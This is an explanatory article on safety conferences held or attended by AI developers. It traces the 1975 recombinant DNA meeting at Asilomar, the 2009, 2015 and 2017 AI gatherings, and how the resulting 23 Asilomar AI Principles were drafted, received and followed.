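# Conferences Run by AI Developers and Their Role in Setting Safety Norms

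## What these meetings are, and the 1975 precedent at Asilomar

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, meet regularly with one another, with governments and with outside researchers to discuss how to make their systems safe. Some of these meetings end with a list of promises. Most are voluntary commitments, which a company makes in public and can break without legal penalty. Any force they have comes from norms, the shared expectations of conduct that people follow partly because others do. All these meetings raise the question of whether the people who build a risky technology can set its rules by meeting, since they usually understand it best but also have the most to lose from strict rules.

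The host has a lot of influence over a meeting because it picks the guests and writes the agenda. Developers occasionally host meetings themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and it holds workshops on safety. More often a nonprofit or scientific body hosts and developers attend as guests, as in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, brought AI researchers and company leaders to the Asilomar conference centre in California. Governments also host meetings. In Seoul in May 2024, half a year after the first such summit at Bletchley Park in England, sixteen companies signed a set of safety commitments. The host's identity matters less than it seems to, because a guest can also have a good deal of influence, for instance by paying for the event or drafting the text.

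Decades before the 2017 meeting at Asilomar, molecular biologists met there in February 1975 to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Both supporters and critics of self-governance by scientists or companies have cited the 1975 meeting ever since. AI safety researchers took an early interest in it, and Grace wrote a case study of it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

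### The 1975 conference

The trouble began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a younger microbiologist, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed putting the hybrid into the bacterium. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed. Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, when it turned the biologists' recommendations into rules. By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made DNA far easier to cut and join. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy gave the job to Berg.

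Berg's committee replied in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked the NIH director to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two of the eleven signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had done the work that prompted the concern, so they were asking for limits on their own research.

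The moratorium was "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The bacterial geneticist Roy Curtiss sent colleagues around the world hundreds of copies of a sixteen-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments of the first type he already had under way. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did this kind of work then that one could, in a way, keep it under control.

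The Academy sponsored the meeting, and NIH's cancer institute and the National Science Foundation paid for it. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, they invited people the session chairmen had chosen, people doing or planning such research, and experts who could help assess the hazards. They did not seek official representatives of governments or agencies. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from US institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Most participants worked at universities or public institutes, but Fredrickson's list of names includes a handful of people from company laboratories, such as Merck, General Electric and G.D. Searle. Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, recalled in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of five nonscientists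 invited. The reporters had to agree not to file stories until the conference ended.

For three days the biologists mostly gave one another technical talks. On the third morning someone handed out an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists. The group wrote that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, and it wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The attendees did not formally discuss the letter. That evening a panel of lawyers described what a court might do to a laboratory after an accident, and one of them suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this frightened the scientists into uniting. The organisers stayed up that night writing a provisional statement.

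The organisers had until noon the next day to get the statement approved. Berg wanted an informal consensus, but Sydney Brenner, a British organiser, forced a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Participants argued over the details until the lunch bell, when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Cohen, who protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. The participants had argued for hours over which experiments needed which precautions, but said almost nothing about who would check compliance. One section of the draft never came up for discussion, and Berg and colleagues left it out of the final version, attaching instead an outline of how somebody might monitor compliance.

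What it did produce was a way of matching precautions to risk. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which appeared in June 1975, the organisers proposed two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory by means of equipment, air pressure and careful habits. Biological containment relies on weakened bacteria, and on weakened vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell), which cannot survive or spread outside. The organisers then set out four levels:

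| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms with no sign that the added DNA makes them much more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of an agent that could cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened hosts and vectors |
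| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature usually needed only the minimal level. Cloning random fragments of DNA from warm-blooded animals needed both the moderate level and weakened hosts, because the fragments might contain unknown viruses. The organisers wanted a few experiments postponed, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes. They called all these assignments provisional. Because nobody could estimate the risk, it was sensible to start with high protection and change it as evidence came in.

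### From recommendations to rules

On 28 February 1975, the day after the vote, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Permanent rules took another sixteen months. The committee debated three versions in public meetings, and the NIH director consulted a second committee, which included advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. When NIH (1976) announced the guidelines on 23 June, it noted that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions, so the biologists' text had served, at least at first, as a minimum standard.

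Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, explained the finished system in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). NIH defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3, and assigned each type of experiment a combination. Cloning random fragments of bird DNA required P3 and EK2. The same work with primate DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the primate work was possible only in the few laboratories that had P4 facilities. NIH also forbade the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazard and certify that suitable facilities existed. A local biohazard committee had to inspect the facilities, and NIH's reviewers checked the applicant's judgment.

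The guidelines' force came from NIH funding. They covered NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and several other federal agencies applied them to their grantees too. For privately funded research, Singer could report only that people expected extensive voluntary compliance. The analogy with AI is weakest here. Most of the biologists in 1975 depended on public grants, and their funder could make their recommendations a condition of funding. The leading AI developers are private companies funded by revenue and investment, and no agency can use control of their funding to impose similar conditions.

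City governments filled part of the gap. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the board went beyond the NIH guidelines, and that other towns in Greater Boston copied the idea until the area had ninety local regulations by 2024. Companies soon accounted for 95% or more of the technique's use there. The area became the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and Scheffler argues that firms came to welcome local rules because they made public reaction more predictable for investors. This is one region's history, and Harvard and MIT would have drawn companies anyway, but it counts against the assumption that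 outside regulation must hurt a young industry.

### Critics and defenders

Critics often accuse meetings of this kind of capture and ethics washing. Capture occurs when rules or debate meant to serve the public come to serve the industry concerned. Ethics washing means using statements of principle to look responsible, or to delay regulation, without changing conduct. The charge of ethics washing does not fit the 1975 case well, because scientists stopped experiments and then paid for expensive containment. The charge of capture deserves more attention, and its best-known version concerns the agenda.

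Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha wrote *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) when biologists were proposing Asilomar as a model for governing gene editing. They argue that scientists at such meetings first narrow the question to the risks they know best, then treat anyone who asks a different question as ill-informed. In 1975 the participants focused on how to stop dangerous organisms from escaping a laboratory. They did not take up the deliberate release of modified organisms, ownership of the technology, or its effects on farmers and food supplies. No one came from the developing world. The omitted issues returned two decades later in the fight over genetically modified crops, which involved boycotts, wrecked research plots and a case at the World Trade Organization. The three also quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

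The organisers' motives lend the charge some support. Berg later wrote of a fear that public debate would put "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*. The public had wider worries from the start. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) traces them to a debate about redesigning human beings that had run since the 1960s in the United States and West Germany, and cites a 1975 *New York Times* report that linked recombinant DNA with "armies of obedient slaves". Graded laboratory precautions could not address these worries. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, adds that self-regulation may secure scientists' autonomy in the short run but has ended up creating distrust.

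Some of this criticism goes too far. Jasanoff and her co-authors state that the organisers explicitly excluded ethics from the agenda, but the organisers' report lists "ethical and legal concerns" as one of five subject areas. Participants mainly got law and liability under that heading, so a weaker form of the criticism still holds. It is also hard to show that a broader meeting in 1975 would have prevented the quarrel over crops, which was as much about trade and corporate power as about anything biologists had left out.

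David Baltimore, another of the organisers, defended narrow agendas on practical grounds. In *Why We Need a Summit on Human Gene Editing*, Baltimore (2016) explained that a later summit would deal only with humans because a three-day meeting that takes on everything becomes too diffuse to settle anything. This is a fair point about meetings, and the 1975 conference did finish its job, but it is a weaker answer to Kennedy, because a narrow meeting can still have a broad guest list. Baltimore also wrote that the organisers of 1975 recognised a responsibility to include a broad community, which is hard to reconcile with their invitations. Fredrickson defends the conference differently, arguing that one should judge it by what people knew at the time. He rules out as evidence the absence of the feared accidents over the following fifteen years, even though it would have helped his side.

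The dispute continued at the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, when about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar again. The *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* page from Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute lists the meeting among its organisers' work on AI, pathogens and other current problems in biotechnology. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the lead organiser, the historian Luis Campos, told the audience that people remember 1975 in three competing ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as needless harm to science, or as an elitist exercise in exclusion. This time the organisers invited social scientists, artists, indigenous organisations and many young researchers. They also abandoned the idea of a single statement. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) reports that the participants produced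 27 separate "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of them for publication.

### How a meeting can change conduct

A meeting can't enforce its conclusions, so it has to influence people in other ways. One is agenda-setting, or influencing which problems people discuss. The 1975 conference made containment the subject, and NIH, Congress and the newspapers then argued largely about it. Another is common knowledge. A scientist who privately thinks an experiment unwise may still do it for fear that a rival will do it first. After a show of hands in one room, everybody knows what the others have accepted, and knows that the others know it too, so holding back seems like less of a sacrifice. Scientists also risk their reputations if they break a promise that their colleagues saw them make.

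The last route is text that a regulator later copies. The essay on Making Science Public uses this route to explain why the two Asilomar meetings differ. It argues that scientists in 1975 made a promise, which NIH could turn into a rule, whereas in 2025 they made requests of other people, which bound nobody and left a regulator with nothing to adopt. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the 1975 organisers also wrote that they "urge individual scientists" to use their proposals. NIH mainly needed detail, and it received a scale of precautions and a list of experiments to place on it. An official could use these whether the scientists had promised to follow them or only asked others to.

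Promises are less effective when nobody checks that they are kept. Before the conference, Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, had persuaded his superiors to share potentially hazardous viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions. Fredrickson records that some of those who signed did not keep to it.

Suppose an AI developer has promised to run a safety test before releasing a model. Skipping the test saves it time and money worth *g*, but somebody notices the breach with probability *p*, and exposure then does the developer harm worth *L* through lost customers, departing staff or hostile regulators. The expected loss from skipping is *pL*, so a developer that weighs only these gains and losses keeps the promise when *pL* is at least *g*. If, for illustration, *g* = 10 and *L* = 30, a check on the developer must raise *p* to at least one third.

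Vague promises tend to leave *p* well below that. If a company says only "We will test our models", there is no point at which it has plainly broken its promise. With a deadline, anyone can see after that date whether the test results are missing. A public report raises *p* because outsiders can compare its claims with the company's behaviour. It may also raise *L*, since a false statement in writing is more damaging than silence. An auditor, an outside party who checks whether the company did what it promised, can look at records that the public never sees. That can raise *p* a great deal, provided the company cannot choose what the auditor sees.

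| Situation | *p* | *L* | *g* | *pL* | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague promise | 0.2 | 30 | 10 | 6 | No |
| With a deadline | 0.4 | 30 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| With a public report | 0.3 | 40 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| With an auditor | 0.8 | 30 | 10 | 24 | Yes |
| Deadline, but rivals skip the test | 0.4 | 30 | 20 | 12 | No |
| Auditor, and rivals skip the test | 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 24 | Yes |

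The last two rows show why companies care what their competitors do. If rivals skip the test and release sooner, a developer that stops to test loses customers to them, and its gain from skipping might double to 20. Then *p* must reach two thirds, and the earlier deadline is no longer enough. If *g* rises above 30, even certain detection won't deter the developer from skipping the test. Getting every rival to make the same promise on the same day is an attempt to keep *g* down, though it can misfire, because a company surrounded by careful competitors may see a chance to get ahead of them. Rivals can also lower *L*, because when every company has broken the same promise, angry customers have no better company to switch to.

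## The first AI gatherings, 2009 to 2017, and the Asilomar AI Principles

### The 2009 panel

AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in February 2009, before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of a scientific society called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had commissioned a study of where the technology might lead in the long run. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members of the study's panel, nearly all of them computer scientists and most of them at universities. Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met at Asilomar on the weekend of 21 and 22 February.

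AAAI had asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed, whether machines might match or surpass human intelligence, and what problems this would create for society. The members split into three groups, one for long-term fears, one for nearer problems, and one for ethics and law. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. They also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group on long-term fears suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and drawing attention back to nearer problems.

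The panel was more concerned about those nearer-term problems. Its members worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that studied particular people over a long period and then secretly acted against them. They knew of no such case but wanted research on defences to start before one occurred. They asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused serious harm that nobody had foreseen, and how living with machines that imitated emotions would affect people. Even the sceptics about runaway AI wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do.

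Horvitz and Selman had picked Asilomar partly for its symbolism, and they hoped to produce a report as crisp as the biologists'. But they thought the two situations were very different, because the biologists had met during a moratorium in a fast-moving field, while AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing. The New York Times covered the meeting under the headline *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), which was close to the opposite of what the panel concluded. Horvitz told the paper that the field would have had to make some sort of statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati". So the study was partly meant to answer alarm from outside the field. The panel was probably right about the years just ahead, but it was hardly neutral. Its members were AI researchers who had considered in private whether the public should fear AI research,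 and part of their advice was to explain to the public why it shouldn't.

The meeting produced no promises. Members of the panel presented their findings in July at the IJCAI (2009) conference in Pasadena, a large international meeting of AI researchers. The study also led to a much longer one, which Stanford University hosts. In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz traces that project to the 2009 panel.

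### Puerto Rico, January 2015

By the next gathering, companies were helping with the planning. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee, five of whom worked for large technology companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Peter Norvig was Google's director of research, and Horvitz was still at Microsoft. Money and organisational support came from the Institute, from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge.

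The organisers excluded journalists and used the Chatham House rule, promising that nobody's remarks would circulate without permission, which they said would encourage candid discussion. The caption to the group photograph lists 79 people, including AI professors, economists, lawyers, Elon Musk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, also attended. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also includes biographies of a senior manager from Google's public policy team and the person who ran executive communications for the company's research, which suggests that Google was following the policy debate as closely as the science.

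The programme had a three-hour session on each of four subjects: the economy, how and when people might build human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law. Selman spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, less than six years after chairing the panel that had doubted it. The law session opened with the question of how legislators could "best protect the AI industry and consumers". One worry was that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, carmakers would face 16,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths and get no credit for the lives saved. That is a fair concern for manufacturers, but nobody on the panel represented people injured by machines.

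The conference's public result was an open letter. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than seventy researchers had signed it by 11 January, including all three DeepMind founders. *AI Magazine* printed the letter at the end of the year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with ten named authors. Six of the ten were from companies: Horvitz, the three DeepMind founders, and the two founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up. Its argument was that AI was advancing steadily and could do enormous good, so researchers should study how to get the benefits and avoid the pitfalls. It included no request that anyone slow down or accept a rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015)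 eventually recorded 11,251 signatures.

A longer companion paper, also called *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave examples of the research the signers had in mind. Its technical topics were verification (whether a system meets its specification), validity (whether the specification is the right one), security against attackers, and control (whether people can still correct a system after it has gone wrong). It also covered unemployment, liability and autonomous weapons.

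Within days, on 15 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) announced that Musk was giving $10 million for the Future of Life Institute to distribute as grants, most of it for technical research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him giving the letter as a reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended another $1,186,000. Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help ensure* reported that the first round of grants came to about $7 million for 37 projects. These included $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk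 aims to save world from evil AI*.

This was a large effect for a subject that had almost no funding. A nonbinding letter had made it respectable to pay for safety research. The meeting had no comparable effect on competition. That December, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both been in San Juan, helped found OpenAI, which became DeepMind's main rival.

### The 2017 conference

The Institute's second conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, just after a workshop where recipients of the 2015 grants presented their research. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists the sponsors as Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, Open Philanthropy, and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, an academic research centre. No AI company was a sponsor, but Musk was a co-chair of OpenAI at the time. He also spoke on the conference's best-known panel and signed the principles that came out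 of it. The DeepMind founders had left the organising committee, but three of its seven members worked in industry, at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

Blue and Hogan, two communication scholars, put the attendance at more than a thousand, but this must be a mistake, because Conn's list has 156 names. Some of them are:

| Where they worked | Some of those who came |
|---|---|
| Google and DeepMind | Larry Page, Eric Schmidt, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman |
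| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano |
| Other companies | Yann LeCun (Facebook), Andrew Ng (Baidu), Tom Gruber (Apple), Guru Banavar (IBM) |
| Universities | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Daniela Rus (MIT), Jeffrey Sachs (Columbia) |
| Organisations working on AI risk | Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) |
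| Government and civil society | Jason Matheny (a US intelligence research agency), Irakli Beridze (a United Nations crime institute), Anthony Romero (American Civil Liberties Union), Steve Goose (Human Rights Watch) |

The confidentiality rule was jokingly called the "FrieNDA", after non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Under the rule, the Institute published talks and slides only with the speaker's consent, which most gave. Attendees could write about the conference as long as they did not report who had said what.

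Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by a blogger who attended with no background in AI, describes the event as a coming-out party for safety research. A popular talk about "breaking the taboo" on the subject included the story of a postdoctoral researcher who hid his AI safety work from his professor, then discovered that the professor was secretly studying it too. This is almost exactly the common-knowledge problem, and applause from a room full of famous people is a good way to solve it. The blogger also observed that the conference established that everyone agreed on the value of this research in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

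The first afternoon was about automation and jobs, but nobody on the programme came from a trade union. Economists and executives discussed displaced workers, and the blogger heard much enthusiasm for teaching unemployed truck drivers to code. Most of the guests were American or European. When discussing arms races, the attendees realised they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, whose cooperation they would need.

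Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise the conference mainly for these absences. They argue that the Institute copied the worst feature of the 1975 model, the assumption that the people who build a technology are the best people to set the terms of debate about it. They also think the conference promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a key moral priority, and strengthened the industry's control over AI policy. Their most useful evidence comes from a meeting in 2000, where many of the organisers of the 1975 conference discussed whether their model still worked. The participants decided that it did not, because genetics had become a business and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. The commercial interests in AI were much larger in 2017, and company representatives spoke at the conference.

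Blue and Hogan are less convincing when they write that much of the conference was about ways to avoid regulation. The session they quote was about how to update laws and treaties so that they "keep pace with AI", which is closer to a request for regulation. Their charge about longtermism is stronger, because the blogger, who was sympathetic, described an afternoon on superintelligence placed between respectable topics such as biased algorithms so that cautious professors would have an excuse to attend.

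Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the Institute's founders, responded for the organisers, telling Gizmodo that they hoped to involve a very diverse set of people but also to "ground the process in the expert knowledge of the AI developers". In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge centre and attended the conference, praised the AI community's leadership and looked forward to more partners from around the world. Aguirre is right that developers had knowledge nobody else had. That was a reason to invite them, but it does not explain why so few of the people who would have to live with the results attended.

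### How the organisers arrived at 23 principles

The organisers began drafting the Asilomar AI Principles before the conference in California. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views about how to manage it. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. Then they surveyed attendees, asked for improvements and additions, and rewrote the draft substantially.

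At Asilomar, small groups went through the new draft over lunch. They improved some principles, invented others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. At the blogger's table, a Harvard professor explained the moral ideas behind each principle and led the group to what seemed the obviously right answer. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes and others became very emotional. He heard that people at some tables "did everything short of come to blows". Finally, the organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle and kept those that at least 90% supported.

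The threshold let a small group block a principle. If all 156 people on Conn's list answered the survey, sixteen refusals were enough. The conference programme lists eighteen speakers under a technology company or OpenAI, so a principle that most of them disliked had little chance of being adopted. There is no sign that they voted together, though, and several were more worried about AI than the academics were.

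Such a rule favours wording that nobody objects to. The blogger called most of the drafts "generic platitudes" and found it funny to watch a bunch of geniuses debate them. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed, pointed out to Conn in *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) that "beneficial" means different things to different people and that it is rare to benefit everybody. The principle on catastrophic risk requires efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", but Lin noted that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can justify almost anything. He also told Gizmodo that people at the conference talked a lot about aligning AI with human values and very little about what those values are.

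A detailed statement can still win nearly unanimous support, as the biologists' statement did in 1975. The biologists had stopped some of their experiments and wanted to restart them, so they had a strong reason to accept rules they disliked. Nobody at the 2017 conference had stopped any work, so opponents of a precise principle lost nothing if it failed.

Aguirre defended the vagueness by saying he hoped people would interpret the goal of beneficial intelligence "in many ways", because the important thing at that stage was to get developers thinking about the consequences of their tools. Inverse quoted the Institute's admission that the list was "by no means comprehensive" and open to differing interpretations. Lin signed because several bodies, including Stanford and the White House, had already published principles, and he thought somebody needed to combine the best of them. These are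 reasonable defences of a first draft, but Gizmodo noticed that the organisers had made no provision for updating the list, and the 23 principles have not changed. The Institute did set up an online forum, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where anyone could comment after the text was final.

### What the principles ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come in three groups. The first five, on research, cover its goal and funding, links with policymakers, openness among researchers, and competition. The next thirteen, on ethics and values, cover safety, explanations for harm, privacy, human control, the sharing of benefits, and weapons. The last five concern the longer term, including superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

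Only the fifth principle, on race avoidance, is a direct instruction to developers. It says that rival teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The blogger recorded the reasoning that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence, and the first to reach it gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests. Lin supported the principle but thought cooperation needed a shared professional culture, which AI lacked. Anyone who can write code can work on AI, whereas architects, doctors and lawyers must be trained and licensed, and their professions can write codes of ethics because it is clear who belongs to them.

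The principle on weapons reads "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not mention companies or specify who should avoid the race and how. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, signed partly because of this principle and told the Institute that such a race was already under way. The principle on shared benefit reads "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." Under a separate principle, the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly.

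The Asilomar Principles are strictest about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or builds a better version. Systems designed to do this in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", while most of the other principles use "should". The AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public about this possibility in 2009. Eight years later, at least 90% of attendees at a conference that included many leading AI researchers thought it needed strict control.

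Not everyone who signed the principles fully agreed with them. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but told the Institute that one principle bothered him. He agreed that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but he thought the principle implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and that this distracted from job losses and from terrorists using AI, which worried him much more.

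Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had written about the ethics of AI, argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that the list left out what the public would need most. Two of the principles call for transparency, one about why an AI system caused harm and the other about AI in court decisions. Hibbard wanted developers to tell everyone what each advanced system was for and how it worked. Otherwise, he argued, people would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities fairly. He cited Volkswagen, which had used secret software to cheat on emissions tests, as an example of misplaced trust. His more original worry was that the owners of AI companions that talk to us all day and are more intelligent than we are could sell influence over our opinions without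 our noticing, much as free internet services already sell advertising.

Hibbard considered the objection that openness would help bad actors build dangerous AI. He replied that advanced systems need so much computing power, electricity and data that governments could detect them, and that a better algorithm gives a rival a lead of only a year or two. This was optimistic, because a government can find a large data centre without knowing what is running inside it, and a year or two can matter a lot in a race.

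Hibbard had attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar. By his account, neither were David Hanson and Ben Goertzel, who had co-written an article with him the year before arguing for transparency. Any of them, he wrote, could have argued at Asilomar for a strong transparency principle. But the principle would also have needed 90% of the vote in a room with many people whose employers kept their methods secret. Hibbard also does not mention that the fourth principle includes a call for transparency, though only "among researchers and developers". When Gizmodo suggested that even this was unrealistic in such a competitive industry, Aguirre called the issue important and difficult. He hoped that the Partnership on AI, a new industry group, would make the benefits of taking part outweigh the competitive disadvantage of sharing.

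### Signatures and a resolution in California

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, and the total later reached 5,720. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Hassabis, Musk, Bengio, Stephen Hawking and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, among the signatories, and claims the support of AI research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. They signed as individuals, so even the signature of a company's head did not commit the company to the principles.

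California's legislature endorsed the principles the following year. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) shows that the resolution had 73 sponsors and passed the Assembly in June and the Senate on 30 August. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. Kevin Kiley, the member who led the effort, said that the resolution would help to reinforce "California's competitive edge in the field of artificial intelligence", although the principles warn against racing.

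The Institute called the vote historic and acknowledged that the principles create no enforceable rules. Unlike the biologists' statement, which the National Institutes of Health could turn into rules, the text had no tests, thresholds or precautions that an official could apply. In 2023, the Assembly passed a second resolution by 74 votes to none, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023). The resolution then went to a Senate committee, the last step on record.

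Gizmodo had pointed out at the start that developers could violate the principles without consequences. Lin replied that norms can work without law. The United States had never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, he said, but it followed the ban because breaking such a strong norm would be too politically damaging. That example weakened in November 2024, when the US government approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Lin told Conn in 2017 that principles were "much better than nothing" but would not stop many people from doing bad things.

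### The principles against the record

Nobody has audited companies against the Asilomar principles, and doing so would be hard because no one can describe an act that would break some of the 23. For example, a developer that gives away a chatbot can claim to follow the principle that AI should benefit as many people as possible, and so can one that charges for everything and spends the money on medical research. For such principles, the chance *p* of catching a breach in the earlier model is zero.

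The Asilomar principle on weapons opposes an arms race but does not forbid companies to make weapons. In 2018, after its staff protested over a military contract, Google promised not to design AI for weapons. It withdrew the promise in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar principles, announced the change with James Manyika, a Google executive who had spoken at the Puerto Rico conference. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. The change was plainly a retreat from Google's own promise, but it is harder to call it a breach of the Asilomar principle. Google could even argue that a strong lead for democracies prevents an arms race, though countries in arms races usually make similar claims. In September 2026, at a forum in New York cosponsored by the Future of Life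 Institute, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The principle on self-improvement is much more relevant now than it was in 2017. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The saving is small, but it is a case of AI helping to build AI, and by 2026 developers were giving their models a growing share of their research. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all cover this danger in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe what they test for and how they will respond. The principle does not define "strict", so the companies decide whether their measures meet it.

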